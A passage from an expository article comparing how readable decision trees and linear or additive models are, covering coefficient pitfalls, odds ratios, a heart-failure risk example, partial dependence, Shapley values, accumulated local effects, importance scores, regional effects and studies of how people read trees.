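& - 18 \cdot (\text{income} \times \text{tenure}) + 10 \cdot (\text{income} \times \text{debt} \times \text{tenure}).
\end{aligned}
$$

Statisticians would still call this a linear model, because each coefficient multiplies one column of data and the results are added. It is no easier to read than the tree. Income's coefficient is positive, although high income lowers the prediction for three quarters of applicants. Tenure has no term of its own. To find debt's effect, a reader has to combine three terms, $40 - 50 \cdot \text{income} + 10 \cdot (\text{income} \times \text{tenure})$, and fill in an applicant's income and tenure.

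Linearity is neither sufficient nor necessary for a variable's effect to be readable. Räz notes that additivity is a weaker property than linearity, and that additive models with a curve for each variable keep much of the readability of linear ones. Readability comes mainly from additivity. If a variable's slope is also constant, we can replace its curve with a single number.

### Units and standardised coefficients

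The size of a coefficient depends on the variable's units, but its sign doesn't. If a lender records debt in dollars instead of thousands of dollars, the coefficient becomes a thousand times smaller and every prediction stays the same. Westreich and Greenland measure smoking in packs a day and age in decades because coefficients per cigarette and per year can look misleadingly small.

Analysts who want to rank variables often standardise them, so that each coefficient refers to a rise of one standard deviation. This removes the units but makes each coefficient depend on how its variable is distributed in the population. Half of our applicants have high debt, which gives debt a standard deviation of 0.5 and a standardised coefficient of 8.75. If only 10% had high debt, the standard deviation would be 0.3 and the same 17.5-point effect would have a standardised coefficient of 5.25. Debt would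 seem to matter less, although its effect on each applicant was unchanged.

A tree avoids the problem of units, because measuring debt in dollars instead of thousands of dollars changes only the threshold. But a tree has no number that a reader could use to rank the variables at a glance.

### Correlated variables

A linear coefficient describes how the prediction changes when one variable increases by one unit and the others stay fixed, even if this rarely happens in the data. Suppose that two variables are always equal. A model with coefficients of 10 and 0 then makes the same predictions as one with 5 and 5, or with 30 and −20, so all three fit equally well however large the sample is. If the correlation is 0.95 instead of 1, the two effects can be estimated separately, but the standard error of each coefficient is about 3.2 times as large as it would be if the variables were uncorrelated.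 In a small sample, the estimated coefficients may easily have the wrong sign.

Even a precisely estimated coefficient may not match the difference seen in the raw data. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* discusses an old example in which half of the treated patients die and half of the untreated patients die. A regression on treatment alone gives a coefficient of zero. But women die more often than men (56% against 40%) and also receive the treatment more often, so adding sex to the regression changes the treatment coefficient to about −4 percentage points. Both coefficients are correct, but the first compares all treated patients with all untreated ones, while the second compares treated and untreated patients of the same sex.

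### Odds ratios and probabilities

Our additive model of the loan tree predicts probabilities directly, but most analysts would use a logistic regression instead. In the same population, the regression's coefficient for debt would be about 1.02 in log-odds. According to the regression, high debt would therefore multiply every applicant's odds of default by 2.8 (the odds ratio).

People often misread such a figure as "2.8 times as likely". For applicants with low income and short tenure, this model's predicted default rises by about 25 points, from 32% to 57%, which is 1.8 times as high. For applicants with high income and long tenure, it rises by about 10 points, from 6% to 16%.

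With more than two outcomes, even the sign of a coefficient can mislead. *Multinomial* logistic regression has a separate set of coefficients comparing each outcome with a baseline outcome. Suppose a borrower has a 50% chance of repaying on time, a 25% chance of repaying late and a 25% chance of defaulting. High debt multiplies the odds of late rather than timely repayment by 1.5, and the odds of default rather than timely repayment by 5. The coefficient for late repayment is positive, but the chance of late repayment falls from 25% to 18% because default becomes so much more likely. *The analysis of randomized response "ever" and "last year" questions*, a study of survey methods, reports effects on probabilities instead of coefficients partly for this reason.

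Product terms in logistic models cause more trouble still. Ai and Norton (2003), in *Interaction terms in logit and probit models*, show that an interaction's effect on the probability can have the opposite sign to the effect one would read from the product term. The log-odds model from earlier, $-3 + 2A + 2B$, makes a convenient example. We can add a negative product term:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = -3 + 2A + 2B - 0.5AB.$$

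When B is 0, A still raises the probability by 22 points, but when B is 1, A now raises it from 26.9% to 62.2%, or by 35 points. The interaction is therefore +13 points in probability, although its coefficient is −0.5. The coefficient correctly describes the interaction only in log-odds, where A adds 2 when B is 0 and 1.5 when B is 1.

That mistake is very common. Ai and Norton found 72 articles in economics journals that used interaction terms in nonlinear models, and none interpreted the coefficient correctly. By 2017 their paper was the tenth most cited economics paper published this century, according to Simonsohn's *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (2017). Medical researchers don't seem to have done much better. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes* examined randomised trials published in leading journals in 2021. Of 41 articles that used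 nonlinear regression to study whether an effect differed between groups, at least 39 misread the interaction coefficient. To get the effect in percentage points, one has to compute predictions for specific cases and subtract them, as with a tree.

### When the output is yes or no

A cutoff can turn additive predictions into the AND function, and the coefficients do not show an interaction that arises this way.

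Even for a computer, a linear classifier is easier to explain than a tree in only some respects. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, compare the two on yes-or-no predictions. Finding the shortest sufficient reason for a prediction is hard for a tree but easy for a linear classifier. For the linear classifier, we rank the conditions by how much each would move the score if it changed, then keep them from the largest down until the rest can't reverse the prediction. But if we fix some of the variables, it is harder for a linear classifier to calculate what share of all combinations of the others would leave the prediction unchanged. In a tree, we can add up the shares leaf by leaf. For a linear classifier, the problem is #P-complete, which means that no efficient exact method is known and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

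### Coefficients and causes

Readers can easily mistake each coefficient in a table for the causal effect of its variable. Westreich and Greenland call this the Table 2 fallacy, because medical papers often print such results in their second table.

Researchers might use a regression to study whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Age and smoking affect the chances of both infection and stroke, so the researchers include them in the regression. If these are the only common causes, the coefficient of HIV gives the whole effect of infection on the log-odds of stroke. The coefficient of smoking leaves out the effect smoking has by making infection more likely, because the regression holds infection fixed. The coefficient of age leaves out any effect age has through smoking or infection.

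Now suppose that an unmeasured factor affects both smoking and stroke. The coefficient of HIV is still right, because the regression holds smoking fixed and the unmeasured factor has no other connection with HIV. But the coefficients of smoking and age are now biased, so a model can be adequate for one variable and misleading for the other two.

Analysts can't fix this within a single regression because all the variables in it share one set of controls, as *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains. Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the main result or fitting a separate model for each variable of interest. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*, a guide for stroke researchers, goes further and says the coefficients of control variables aren't worth reporting.

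Similarly, if a higher income leads people to borrow less, the loan model's income coefficient of −26.5 leaves out that part of income's effect. The tree has the same limitation, because its conditional effects of income also hold debt fixed. A reader can't learn from either model which variables influence which others. But a tree doesn't list the effects in a column, so its readers may be less tempted to compare them.

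### Lipton's objections

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, disputes the common view that linear models are inherently interpretable. A person can't take in thousands of coefficients at once, and Lipton suggests that a compact neural network might be more transparent than a very large linear model or a deep tree. Linear models also often need heavily processed inputs to match the accuracy of more complex models, and nobody can interpret the weight of an input that has no clear meaning. A weight can also change sign depending on which other inputs the model includes. For example, vaccination may have a positive or a negative association with flu risk, depending on whether the model includes old age, infancy and weak immunity, presumably because people at high risk are more likely to get vaccinated.

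Räz accepts much of this but denies that it counts against linear models in particular, because every kind of model gets harder to understand as the number of variables grows. As for fragility, Räz distinguishes understanding a model from using the model to understand the world. If vaccination has a positive weight, it raises the model's prediction by that amount for everybody, and we can understand this about the model without knowing whether vaccination causes flu.

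I think this reply answers the flu example, but it is less convincing for processed inputs, which Räz also puts under the heading of understanding the world. Suppose a lender's model includes debt and the ratio of debt to income. When an applicant's debt rises, the ratio rises too, so debt can't change while everything else in the formula stays fixed. The coefficient of debt therefore doesn't give the effect of debt on the model's output. To find that effect, one has to combine two terms and know the applicant's income. This is a problem with understanding the function itself, and product terms cause the same problem. A product of income and debt is also a processed input. Lin and colleagues are careful to define "linear" relative to a fixed set of inputs, and how easily a coefficient can be read depends on the input it belongs to.

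### Heart failure: a tree and a points score

Doctors have used both kinds of model to estimate the risk of death in patients who arrive at hospital with acute heart failure. Fonarow, Adams and colleagues (2005), in *Risk stratification for in-hospital mortality in acutely decompensated heart failure*, grew a tree from 33,046 hospital stays in a US registry called ADHERE. The algorithm had 39 variables to choose from and used three:

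- blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly, with a threshold of 43 mg/dL
- systolic blood pressure, with a threshold of 115 mm Hg
- creatinine, another measure of kidney function, with a threshold of 2.75 mg/dL.

The share of patients who died in hospital ranged from 2.1% in the lowest-risk leaf to 21.9% in the highest-risk leaf. Fonarow and colleagues report an odds ratio of 12.9 between high-risk and low-risk patients, but the ratio of the two risks is only about 10.4, and the difference is 19.8 percentage points. The tree gave similar results for 32,229 later hospital stays.

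Ebell (2007), in *Predicting Mortality Risk in Patients with Acute Exacerbations of Heart Failure*, applies this tree and a points score to a 72-year-old man with a urea nitrogen of 44, a blood pressure of 108 and a creatinine of 1.8. Other researchers had derived the score from a logistic regression on 2,624 Canadian patients. The tree classes his urea nitrogen as high and his blood pressure and creatinine as low, which gives him a 12.4% risk of dying in hospital. In the score he gets 72 points for his age, −40 for blood pressure, 30 for his breathing rate, 44 for urea nitrogen and 10 for low sodium. His total of 116 means a 30.5% risk of dying within 30 days, though Ebell thinks his real risk is somewhat lower. The two percentages aren't comparable, since they cover different periods and groups of patients, but we can compare how the models respond to changes.

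| Change to the patient | ADHERE tree | 30-day points score |
|---|---|---|
| Urea nitrogen from 44 to 60 | No change | +16 points |
| Urea nitrogen from 44 to 42 | Moves to a lower-risk leaf | −2 points |
| Blood pressure from 108 to 116 | Moves to a lower-risk leaf | No change |
| Creatinine from 1.8 to 3.0 | Rises from 12.4% to 21.9% | No change (not in the score) |

The changes in points would be the same for any other patient with the same starting value, whatever their age or other test results. A reader can also see that one more year of age counts exactly as much as one more unit of urea nitrogen. In the tree, creatinine matters to this man only because his urea nitrogen is high and his blood pressure is low.

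The score isn't linear, however. Blood pressure earns points in bands, and increases in urea nitrogen above 60 add no points. The score is still easy to read because it is additive. Its weakness is in converting points to risk. The 30-day risk runs from 0.8% to 31%, and a doctor can't tell from the points alone how much 16 more points would add to a given patient's risk.

*Avaliação da Acurácia do Escore ADHERE em uma Coorte Brasileira* applied the ADHERE tree to 266 Brazilian hospital patients and also fitted a logistic regression to data from the cohort, so the two methods can be compared on the same patients. Only the tree's first split, on urea, separated patients with different death rates, with an odds ratio of 4.45. The split on blood pressure did not produce the risk groups predicted by the original tree. The regression included urea, age, blood pressure, kidney filtration and sodium,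 and only urea had a statistically significant coefficient.

The two models therefore point to the same variable. The regression's odds ratio for urea, 1.043, is much smaller than 4.45, but it refers to a single unit of urea. A difference of 40 units multiplies the odds by $1.043^{40}$, or about 5.4. With so few patients, neither result shows that blood pressure has no effect.

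## Summarising a variable's effect over the whole tree

A lender can get one number or one curve for debt without replacing the tree with a regression, because several methods compute a summary from the tree's predictions. These methods need only a function that takes an applicant's details and returns a percentage, so they also work on neural networks and on sums of thousands of trees. In the loan tree, high debt changes the prediction by +40, −10 or 0 points, and any summary combines these three effects in some way.

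### Partial dependence

The most popular method is partial dependence, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001. It sets one variable to the same value for every case, leaves everything else as it is, and averages the predictions:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(a, x^{(i)}_{-j}).$$

The loan tree's average prediction would be 18% if every applicant had low debt and 35.5% if every applicant had high debt. The rise of 17.5 points is the average effect of debt, and it matches the debt coefficient of the additive model fitted to the same population. For a numerical variable, the software repeats the calculation at many values and joins the results into a curve.

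Like the coefficient, the rise depends on who applies. If 90% of applicants had high income, it would become a fall of 0.5 points. If exactly eight in nine did, there would be no change, and a reader who saw the flat line might conclude that the tree ignores debt.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, produced such a flat line with simulated data. In their formula, the outcome falls by 5 for each unit increase in $x_2$ when $x_3$ is negative and rises by 5 when $x_3$ is zero or positive. They fitted a sum of trees to 1,000 cases. The partial dependence curve made $x_2$ appear to have no meaningful relationship with the prediction, although a scatterplot of the data shows one.

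### Individual curves

Goldstein and colleagues draw one curve per case instead of averaging over the cases. Each curve shows how the prediction for that case would change if one variable took other values, and the partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. In their simulation, the individual curves form two groups, one rising and one falling.

For debt in the loan tree, each curve is a line between two points. Half the lines rise by 40 points, a quarter fall by 10 and a quarter are flat. If debt interacted with no other variable, all the lines would be parallel. It can be hard to see whether lines are parallel when they start at different heights, so Goldstein and colleagues also shift every curve to start at zero.

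Herbinger (2023), in *On Grouping and Partitioning Approaches in Interpretable Machine Learning*, uses a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic, and draws curves showing how individual passengers' predicted chance of survival would change with age. For a 19-year-old woman in first class, the predicted chance is 96.7%, and it would be slightly lower if she were older or a young girl. For a 22-year-old man in third class, it is far lower, and it would rise steeply if he were a child. The average curve over all 891 passengers describes neither of them well.

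Individual curves show every conditional effect, but not which variable causes the differences. A reader who sees three kinds of line for debt still has to find out that income and tenure separate them. Colouring the lines by a second variable helps if the analyst guesses the right one. Goldstein and colleagues coloured the curves by number of rooms in a model of house prices near Boston, and found that older housing tended to raise the predicted price in areas with larger homes and lower it in areas with smaller ones. Such patterns are hard to see when there are several interacting variables and hundreds of curves.

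### Functional ANOVA

Another approach keeps the averages but adds terms for what they leave out. The functional ANOVA (from "analysis of variance") writes the prediction as a constant, a part for each variable, a part for each pair, and so on:

$$f(x) = g_0 + \sum_j g_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} g_{jk}(x_j, x_k) + \dots$$

Many sets of parts add up to the same predictions, because we can always shift some of an interaction into the single-variable parts or back. When the variables are independent, requiring every part except the constant to average to zero over each of its variables makes the set of parts unique. The constant is then the mean prediction, 26.75%, and each single-variable part is the partial dependence minus that mean. For debt this is −8.75 points if debt is low and +8.75 if it is high. The part for a pair is their joint partial dependence minus the constant and the two single-variable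 parts.

In the loan tree, each part takes only two values, one positive and one negative, of equal size.

| Part | Size in percentage points | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 13.25 | 43.6% |
| Debt | 8.75 | 19.0% |
| Tenure | 3.25 | 2.6% |
| Income and debt | 11.25 | 31.4% |
| Income and tenure | 3.25 | 2.6% |
| Debt and tenure | 1.25 | 0.4% |
| All three | 1.25 | 0.4% |

The single-variable parts account for 65% of the variance and interactions account for the other 35%, nearly all of it between income and debt. A reader can therefore see how much the single-variable curves leave out and which variables to examine together.

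Lengerich and colleagues give an exact algorithm for models made of trees. It starts with the table of values for the highest-order combination, subtracts the average of each row or column, and adds that average to the table for the remaining variables. It repeats this until every row and column averages zero, then moves down to the next order. The averages are weighted by how common each combination is, and they stress that nobody can interpret the parts without these weights. If 90% of applicants had high incomes, debt's own part would shrink from 8.75 points to 0.25, even though the tree would be the same.

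The decomposition loses no information, since its parts add up to the exact predictions, but it can be long. With three variables it has seven parts besides the constant, and with ten it can have 1,023. Parts that involve more than two variables are also hard to draw.

### The H-statistic

Friedman and Popescu, in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, condense a pair's interaction into one number, the H-statistic. It compares the joint partial dependence of two variables with the sum of their separate ones:

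$$H_{jk}^2 = \frac{\sum_i \left[\mathrm{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik}) - \mathrm{PD}_j(x_{ij}) - \mathrm{PD}_k(x_{ik})\right]^2}{\sum_i \mathrm{PD}_{jk}(x_{ij}, x_{ik})^2},$$

where each function is first shifted to have a mean of zero. The result is the share of the pair's joint variation that the two separate curves miss. It is 0.33 for income and debt, 0.05 for income and tenure, and 0.02 for debt and tenure. A similar statistic tests one variable against all the others together, and for debt it is 0.32.

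H has no sign and can't show whether an effect reverses. Averaged over tenure, high debt raises the prediction by 40 points at low income and lowers it by 5 at high income, while high income lowers the prediction at both levels of debt. The pair has a single H of 0.33, which doesn't show that only debt's effect reverses.

Ranking pairs by H is also risky, because each pair has its own denominator. Suppose two variables have no average effects but together move the prediction by a tenth of a point, in an exclusive-or pattern. Their $H^2$ is 1, three times the figure for income and debt. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) reports a test on simulated data where the true interaction was between $x_1$ and $x_2$. Two other pairs had the highest H, and none of their four variables appeared in the true formula. The differing denominators may be part of the reason.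 To find influential interactions, Friedman and Popescu suggest dividing by the variance of the whole model instead. For the loan tree, this gives the shares in the table above.

Chance alone can also make H greater than zero. To find out by how much, Friedman and Popescu fit an additive model, shuffle its errors and add them back to its predictions to create artificial datasets with no interactions. They then refit the full model to each dataset and calculate H. In a simulation with 100 variables, of which eight mattered, this procedure correctly identified one interaction among three variables and another between two. It found no evidence of interactions for the three variables with purely additive effects.

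### Shapley values

The summaries so far describe the whole population, while Shapley values divide a single prediction among the variables. Lloyd Shapley devised them in game theory to divide a team's winnings among its players. For each applicant, the values add up to the difference between that applicant's prediction and the mean prediction.

Consider an applicant with high income, short tenure and high debt. The tree predicts 15%, which is 11.75 points below the mean. Imagine learning the applicant's three details one at a time. At each stage the best available estimate is the average prediction over the population with the known details fixed, which is again a partial dependence. A variable's Shapley value is the average change in this estimate when the variable becomes known, taken over all possible orders:

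$$\phi_j = \sum_{W \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|W|!\,(p-|W|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(W \cup \{j\}) - v(W)\big].$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $p$ variables, $W$ is the set already known, and $v(W)$ is the estimate based on $W$. With three variables there are six orders.

| Order | Estimate before debt is known | Estimate after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt, income, tenure | 26.75% | 35.5% | +8.75 |
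| Debt, tenure, income | 26.75% | 35.5% | +8.75 |
| Tenure, debt, income | 30% | 37.5% | +7.5 |
| Income, debt, tenure | 13.5% | 11% | −2.5 |
| Income, tenure, debt | 20% | 15% | −5 |
| Tenure, income, debt | 20% | 15% | −5 |

The changes average +2.1 points. The same calculation gives −17.7 for income and +3.8 for tenure, and the three values sum to −11.75, apart from rounding.

According to these values, high debt raised this applicant's predicted risk by 2.1 points. Yet if the applicant had low debt instead, the prediction would rise from 15% to 25%. Both statements are correct because they make different comparisons. The first compares knowing the debt with not knowing it, and in half of the orders the income is still unknown at that point. The second compares two levels of debt for someone whose income and tenure are known. When income is unknown, learning that debt is high raises the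 predicted risk, because the person may well be poor. Once the high income is known, learning that debt is high lowers the predicted risk, as the last three rows show. The change is at most 5 points instead of 10, because the estimate before debt is known already averages over both levels of debt.

The same thing happens for every applicant with high debt.

| Applicant with high debt | Shapley value of debt | Change in prediction if debt were low |
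|---|---|---|
| Low income, short tenure | +14.2 | −40 |
| Low income, long tenure | +14.6 | −40 |
| High income, short tenure | +2.1 | +10 |
| High income, long tenure | +4.2 | 0 |

All four Shapley values for debt are positive among applicants with high debt, and all four are negative among those with low debt. A common plot shows every case's Shapley value for one variable against the variable's value. For debt, all the high-debt points would be above zero and all the low-debt points below. The points would be spread out, which hints at an interaction, but nobody could tell from their signs that debt's effect reverses.

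#### Why people use them, and what can go wrong

Shapley values are popular because they are the only way of dividing up a prediction that satisfies the four conditions listed in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). The values must add up to the prediction's difference from the mean. Variables that contribute equally must get equal values, and a variable that never changes the prediction must get zero. If a model is the sum of two others, its values must be the sums of theirs. None of these conditions requires a variable's value to have the same sign as the effect of changing that variable.

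For a linear model with independent variables, a variable's Shapley value is its coefficient times the difference between the case's value and the average. With a debt coefficient of 17.5, high debt gets +8.75 and low debt gets −8.75. The sign therefore depends partly on which side of the average the applicant is on. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example of a person who wants to change a prediction. The model is $x_1 - x_2^2$, and the person has $x_2 = 4$. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is −3 if $x_2$ is spread evenly between 2 and 5 in the population, and +12 if it is spread evenly between 2 and 8. In both populations the slope at this point is −8, so raising $x_2$ lowers the score.

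*Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) makes a harsher criticism, that a variable can get the largest Shapley value even when it is irrelevant to the prediction, meaning that no irreducible reason for the prediction includes it. A milder case occurs in the loan tree. High income and long tenure guarantee a prediction of 7%, whatever the debt. But for an applicant with high income, long tenure and high debt, debt gets +4.2, which is larger in size than tenure's −3.8. The condition about zeros doesn't prevent this, because debt changes the prediction for other applicants. The criticism is decisive against using Shapley values to find out which facts a prediction depended on, but it doesn't make them wrong as a way to divide up the prediction's distance from the mean.

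Shapley values also depend on the output scale. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) finds that probabilities, log-odds and yes-or-no decisions from the same model can give Shapley values with different signs and rankings. If a lender refuses anyone with a prediction above 22%, the tree leads to refusal for 37.5% of the population but not for the earlier applicant, whose prediction is 15%. Debt contributes −16.7 percentage points to this −37.5-point difference, whereas its Shapley value for the probability was positive.

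### Shapley values for combinations

An obvious improvement is to give pairs and larger groups of variables their own contributions. Computing these can be slow because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of variables. TreeSHAP, a widely used algorithm, avoids exponential computing time for ordinary Shapley values by using the structure of the tree. When it reaches a question about an unknown variable, it follows both branches and weights them by the share of past cases that went each way. *Beyond TreeSHAP*, by Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, extends the idea to combinations of any size with TreeSHAP-IQ, an algorithm that computes the joint contributions in one pass through the tree.

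If the loan tree's breakdown includes combinations of up to three variables, the contributions are the functional-ANOVA parts for the applicant in question. For the applicant at 15%, four of them involve debt:

| Contribution | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| High debt alone | +8.75 |
| High debt with high income | −11.25 |
| High debt with short tenure | −1.25 |
| All three together | −1.25 |

The four numbers add up to −5. If the applicant had low debt, each would have the opposite sign and the total would be +5. The difference between the totals is the 10 points shown in the tree. The ordinary Shapley value of +2.1 comes from the same four numbers, but it includes only half of each pair's contribution and a third of the last number.

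Muschalik and colleagues apply the method to a model of Californian house prices. For one house, the ordinary Shapley value suggests that its latitude raised the predicted price. The fuller breakdown assigns most of that contribution to latitude and longitude together. This means the house's exact location matters, which makes more sense than an effect of latitude alone.

This accuracy again makes the explanation longer. Users can limit it to combinations of at most two variables, but the method then spreads the contributions of larger combinations over the smaller ones. For this applicant, the contribution of debt alone becomes +8.96 instead of +8.75.

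### Correlated variables and accumulated local effects

All combinations of values are equally common in the loan population, but with real data, partial dependence often uses predictions for cases that hardly exist. *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models* (Apley, 2016) simulates 200 cases in which $x_1$ and $x_2$ are nearly equal and the outcome is $x_1 + x_2^2$. A tree with 100 leaves fits the data well. But to compute partial dependence at $x_1 = 0.2$, the software combines this value with every $x_2$ in the data, including values near 1. The data contain no cases like that, so the tree bases its predictions for them on cases with different values, and the resulting curve is far too high at its lower end.

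Averaging the predictions instead over only the cases that have the value in question mixes the variable's effect with the effects of correlated variables. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 80% of low-income applicants and 20% of high-income applicants have high debt. The average prediction is then 50.2% for people with high debt and 16.8% for people with low debt. This gap of 33.4 points is nearly twice the average effect of 17.5 points, because people with high debt are also more likely to have low income.

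Apley's solution, accumulated local effects, combines small differences. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (2026) recommends it as an alternative to partial dependence when variables are correlated. The software divides the variable's range into intervals. For each case in an interval, it moves the variable from the lower end to the upper end and records the change in the prediction. It averages these changes within the interval, then adds up the averages from left to right:

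$$\mathrm{ALE}_j(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{k(x)} \frac{1}{n_k} \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{interval } k} \left[ f(z_k, x^{(i)}_{-j}) - f(z_{k-1}, x^{(i)}_{-j}) \right].$$

Here $z_{k-1}$ and $z_k$ are the ends of interval $k$, $n_k$ is the number of cases in it, and $k(x)$ is the interval that contains $x$. Finally, the software shifts the curve so that its mean is zero. The model makes predictions only for cases close to real ones, and each difference holds the case's other variables fixed, so their effects cancel. In Apley's simulation the curves are close to the true ones. They also take less computation than partial dependence, which needs 25 times as many predictions with 50 intervals.

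In the version of the loan tree that measures debt in dollars, the threshold is \$8,000 for low-income applicants and \$20,000 for high-income applicants with short tenure. Suppose 80% of people who owe about \$8,000 have low income, and everyone who owes about \$20,000 has high income. Half of the population still has low income, and half of each group has short tenure.

| Debt passes | Change in partial dependence | Change in accumulated local effects |
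|---|---|---|
| \$8,000 | +20 | +32 |
| \$20,000 | −2.5 | −5 |

At each amount, the accumulated effects describe the applicants who actually owe about that much, but the curve is still an average. It rises by 32 points and then falls by 5, though no applicant's prediction does both, because the rise comes from low-income applicants and the fall from high-income ones. Herbinger points out that, unlike a partial dependence plot, the curve can't show the individual effects behind it.

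For the function $x_1x_2$ with two standard normal variables whose correlation is $\rho$, the partial dependence of $x_1$ is flat, while its accumulated local effect is the parabola $\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$. Apley considers the choice between them largely academic, because nobody should interpret a single-variable curve in isolation when the interaction is this strong.

Shapley values involve a similar choice. The version above fills in unknown variables from the whole population, so it can create unrealistic cases. Another version fills them in from similar cases, but it can give a nonzero value to a variable that the model never uses. For example, if a tree uses income but not postcode, learning the postcode would still change the estimate, because postcode and income are related. Herbinger suggests the first version for understanding a model and the second for learning about the data, so the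 first is the one to use for finding out what debt does in a tree.

### Importance scores

Many software packages report an importance score for each variable, which measures how strongly the prediction depends on that variable (Zhu and Apley, 2025, *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*). The score does not show whether the variable raises or lowers the prediction, because it is calculated from squared changes or losses of accuracy, which are the same in both cases.

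Two standard scores for independent variables are

$$\text{main} = \mathrm{Var}\big(\mathrm{E}[f \mid x_j]\big), \qquad \text{total} = \mathrm{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(f \mid x_{-j})\big].$$

The main score is the variance of the partial dependence curve. The total score also includes every interaction that involves the variable. In the loan tree, as shares of the variance of the predictions, they are:

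| Variable | Main | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 44% | 78% |
| Debt | 19% | 51% |
| Tenure | 3% | 6% |

The total scores add up to more than 100% because each interaction counts towards the total of every variable in it. If a variable's main and total scores are equal, the model is additive in that variable. The large gap between debt's scores therefore shows that debt interacts with at least one other variable, but not which one or whether debt's effect reverses. If 90% of applicants had high incomes, debt's main score would fall to 0.04%, but its total score would still be 34%. A lender who looked only at the main score would then drop debt, even though it changes some predictions by 40 points.

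Permutation importance, the best-known score, shuffles one variable's values among the cases and measures how much worse the model then predicts. When variables are correlated, shuffling creates unrealistic cases, as partial dependence does. Shuffling only among similar cases avoids this, but an important variable can then get a low score because other variables contain much of the same information. Zhu and Apley consider this second problem just as serious, and propose scores based on accumulated local effects that avoid both.

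They also reject the idea that scores should add up to the variance of the predictions. Suppose a linear model gives the same coefficient to two variables with a strong negative correlation. Their contributions nearly cancel in every case, so the predictions hardly vary and both scores would have to be close to zero. Yet a one-unit change in either variable alone would move the prediction by the full coefficient.

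### Regional effects

If one curve can't represent the whole population, the analyst can divide it until one curve fits each part. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023) do this with a method called GADGET in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*. GADGET searches for splits as CART does, but it groups cases whose individual curves have similar shapes rather than cases with similar outcomes.

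One test of GADGET used a function in which the slope of $x_1$ is +3 if $x_3$ is positive and −3 otherwise. A neural network learned the function from 500 cases, and the partial dependence curve for $x_1$ was nearly flat. GADGET made one split, at about $x_3 = 0$, and the curves within each half were then almost parallel.

For debt in the loan tree, the variance of the effect across applicants is 519 squared points. A split on tenure would lower the average variance within the groups only to 512.5, while a split on income lowers it to 12.5. GADGET would therefore choose income first. Low-income applicants all have the same effect, and a further split on tenure separates the two effects among high-income applicants:

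```
Is income high?
├── No:  high debt adds 40 points
└── Yes: Is job tenure long?
         ├── Yes:  high debt changes nothing
         └── No:   high debt subtracts 10 points
```

This summary is itself a tree. It is the loan tree without its splits on debt, and each end point holds an effect instead of a prediction. A reader interested in debt no longer has to find pairs of leaves and subtract their predictions. But the summary covers only debt. Tenure needs a separate one with three regions, divided by income and debt, and income needs another with four, divided by debt and tenure. Together the three variables have ten regional effects, the same ten that a reader finds by tracing every branch of the loan tree.

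In a larger model the user has to stop splitting much earlier. Herbinger and colleagues note that more splits make the curves more faithful but leave more regions to interpret. *Effector* (Gkolemis, Diou and colleagues, 2024), a software package for regional effects, helps the user decide when to stop by calculating how much of the model's variance the curves reproduce. In the paper's example, a neural network predicts hourly bicycle rentals. One curve per variable reproduces 70.3% of the variance, and two sets of regional curves raise this to 90.2%. Most of the gain comes from the hour of the day, whose curve has two commuting peaks on working days and a single leisure peak on other days. The package rejects splits that add less than one percentage point, including some that only repeat an interaction already covered.

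The resulting model is additive within each region, a form that some other methods build in during training. For the loan tree, a single split on income would raise the share from 65% to 99%, so by that measure there is little reason to split again. A user who stopped there would report that high debt subtracts 5 points for high-income applicants, when it subtracts 10 for half of them and nothing for the rest.

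## How well people read trees and linear models in experiments

Software can calculate all ten regional effects in the loan tree, but a person who has only the drawing must find them by eye. Most experiments on how well people read models test the local question of what a model predicts for one case and why, and few test the global question of what a variable does in general.

### Four tasks with animal trees

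In an early and detailed study, Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues (2016), in *What makes classification trees comprehensible?*, put 98 questions to students, data-mining experts and other computing specialists. The trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into seven classes, such as mammals and insects. Nineteen questions asked for opinions. The other 79 had right answers and belonged to four tasks:

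- say which class the tree gives an animal
- say which of an animal's properties would have to change, and which would have to stay the same, for the tree to put it in a different class
- decide whether the tree agrees with a statement, for example that amphibians have a backbone and do not breathe
- find a property that is unusual in a class, such as being unable to fly among birds.

| Task | People | Correct answers | Average time |
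|---|---|---|---|
| Classify a case | 69 | 97.6% | 17.8 seconds |
| Say what must change | 52 | 87.7% | 27.3 seconds |
| Check a statement | 52 | 96.0% | 15.9 seconds |
| Find an unusual property | 52 | 72.8% | 25.9 seconds |

The first two tasks are local. Classifying an animal requires following one path through the tree, and saying what must change to put it in the other class requires following that path and a second one. The second task's time is inflated because people had to click once for every level of the tree. The last two tasks concern a whole class of animals, but a statement about amphibians may involve only one or two leaves.

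To find an unusual property, a reader has to locate two leaves with the same class, see which has fewer animals, and identify the split that separates them. This task is the most similar of the four to finding a variable's effect, because the reader has to compare leaves. People also got it wrong most often. Experts answered 89% of these questions correctly and students 64%, although all the students had taken at least an introductory course in data mining. The two groups did equally well at checking statements.

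All the participants already knew the animals. This kept differences in background knowledge small, but it may also have helped some people answer correctly even when they misread the tree.

### Question depth and operation counts

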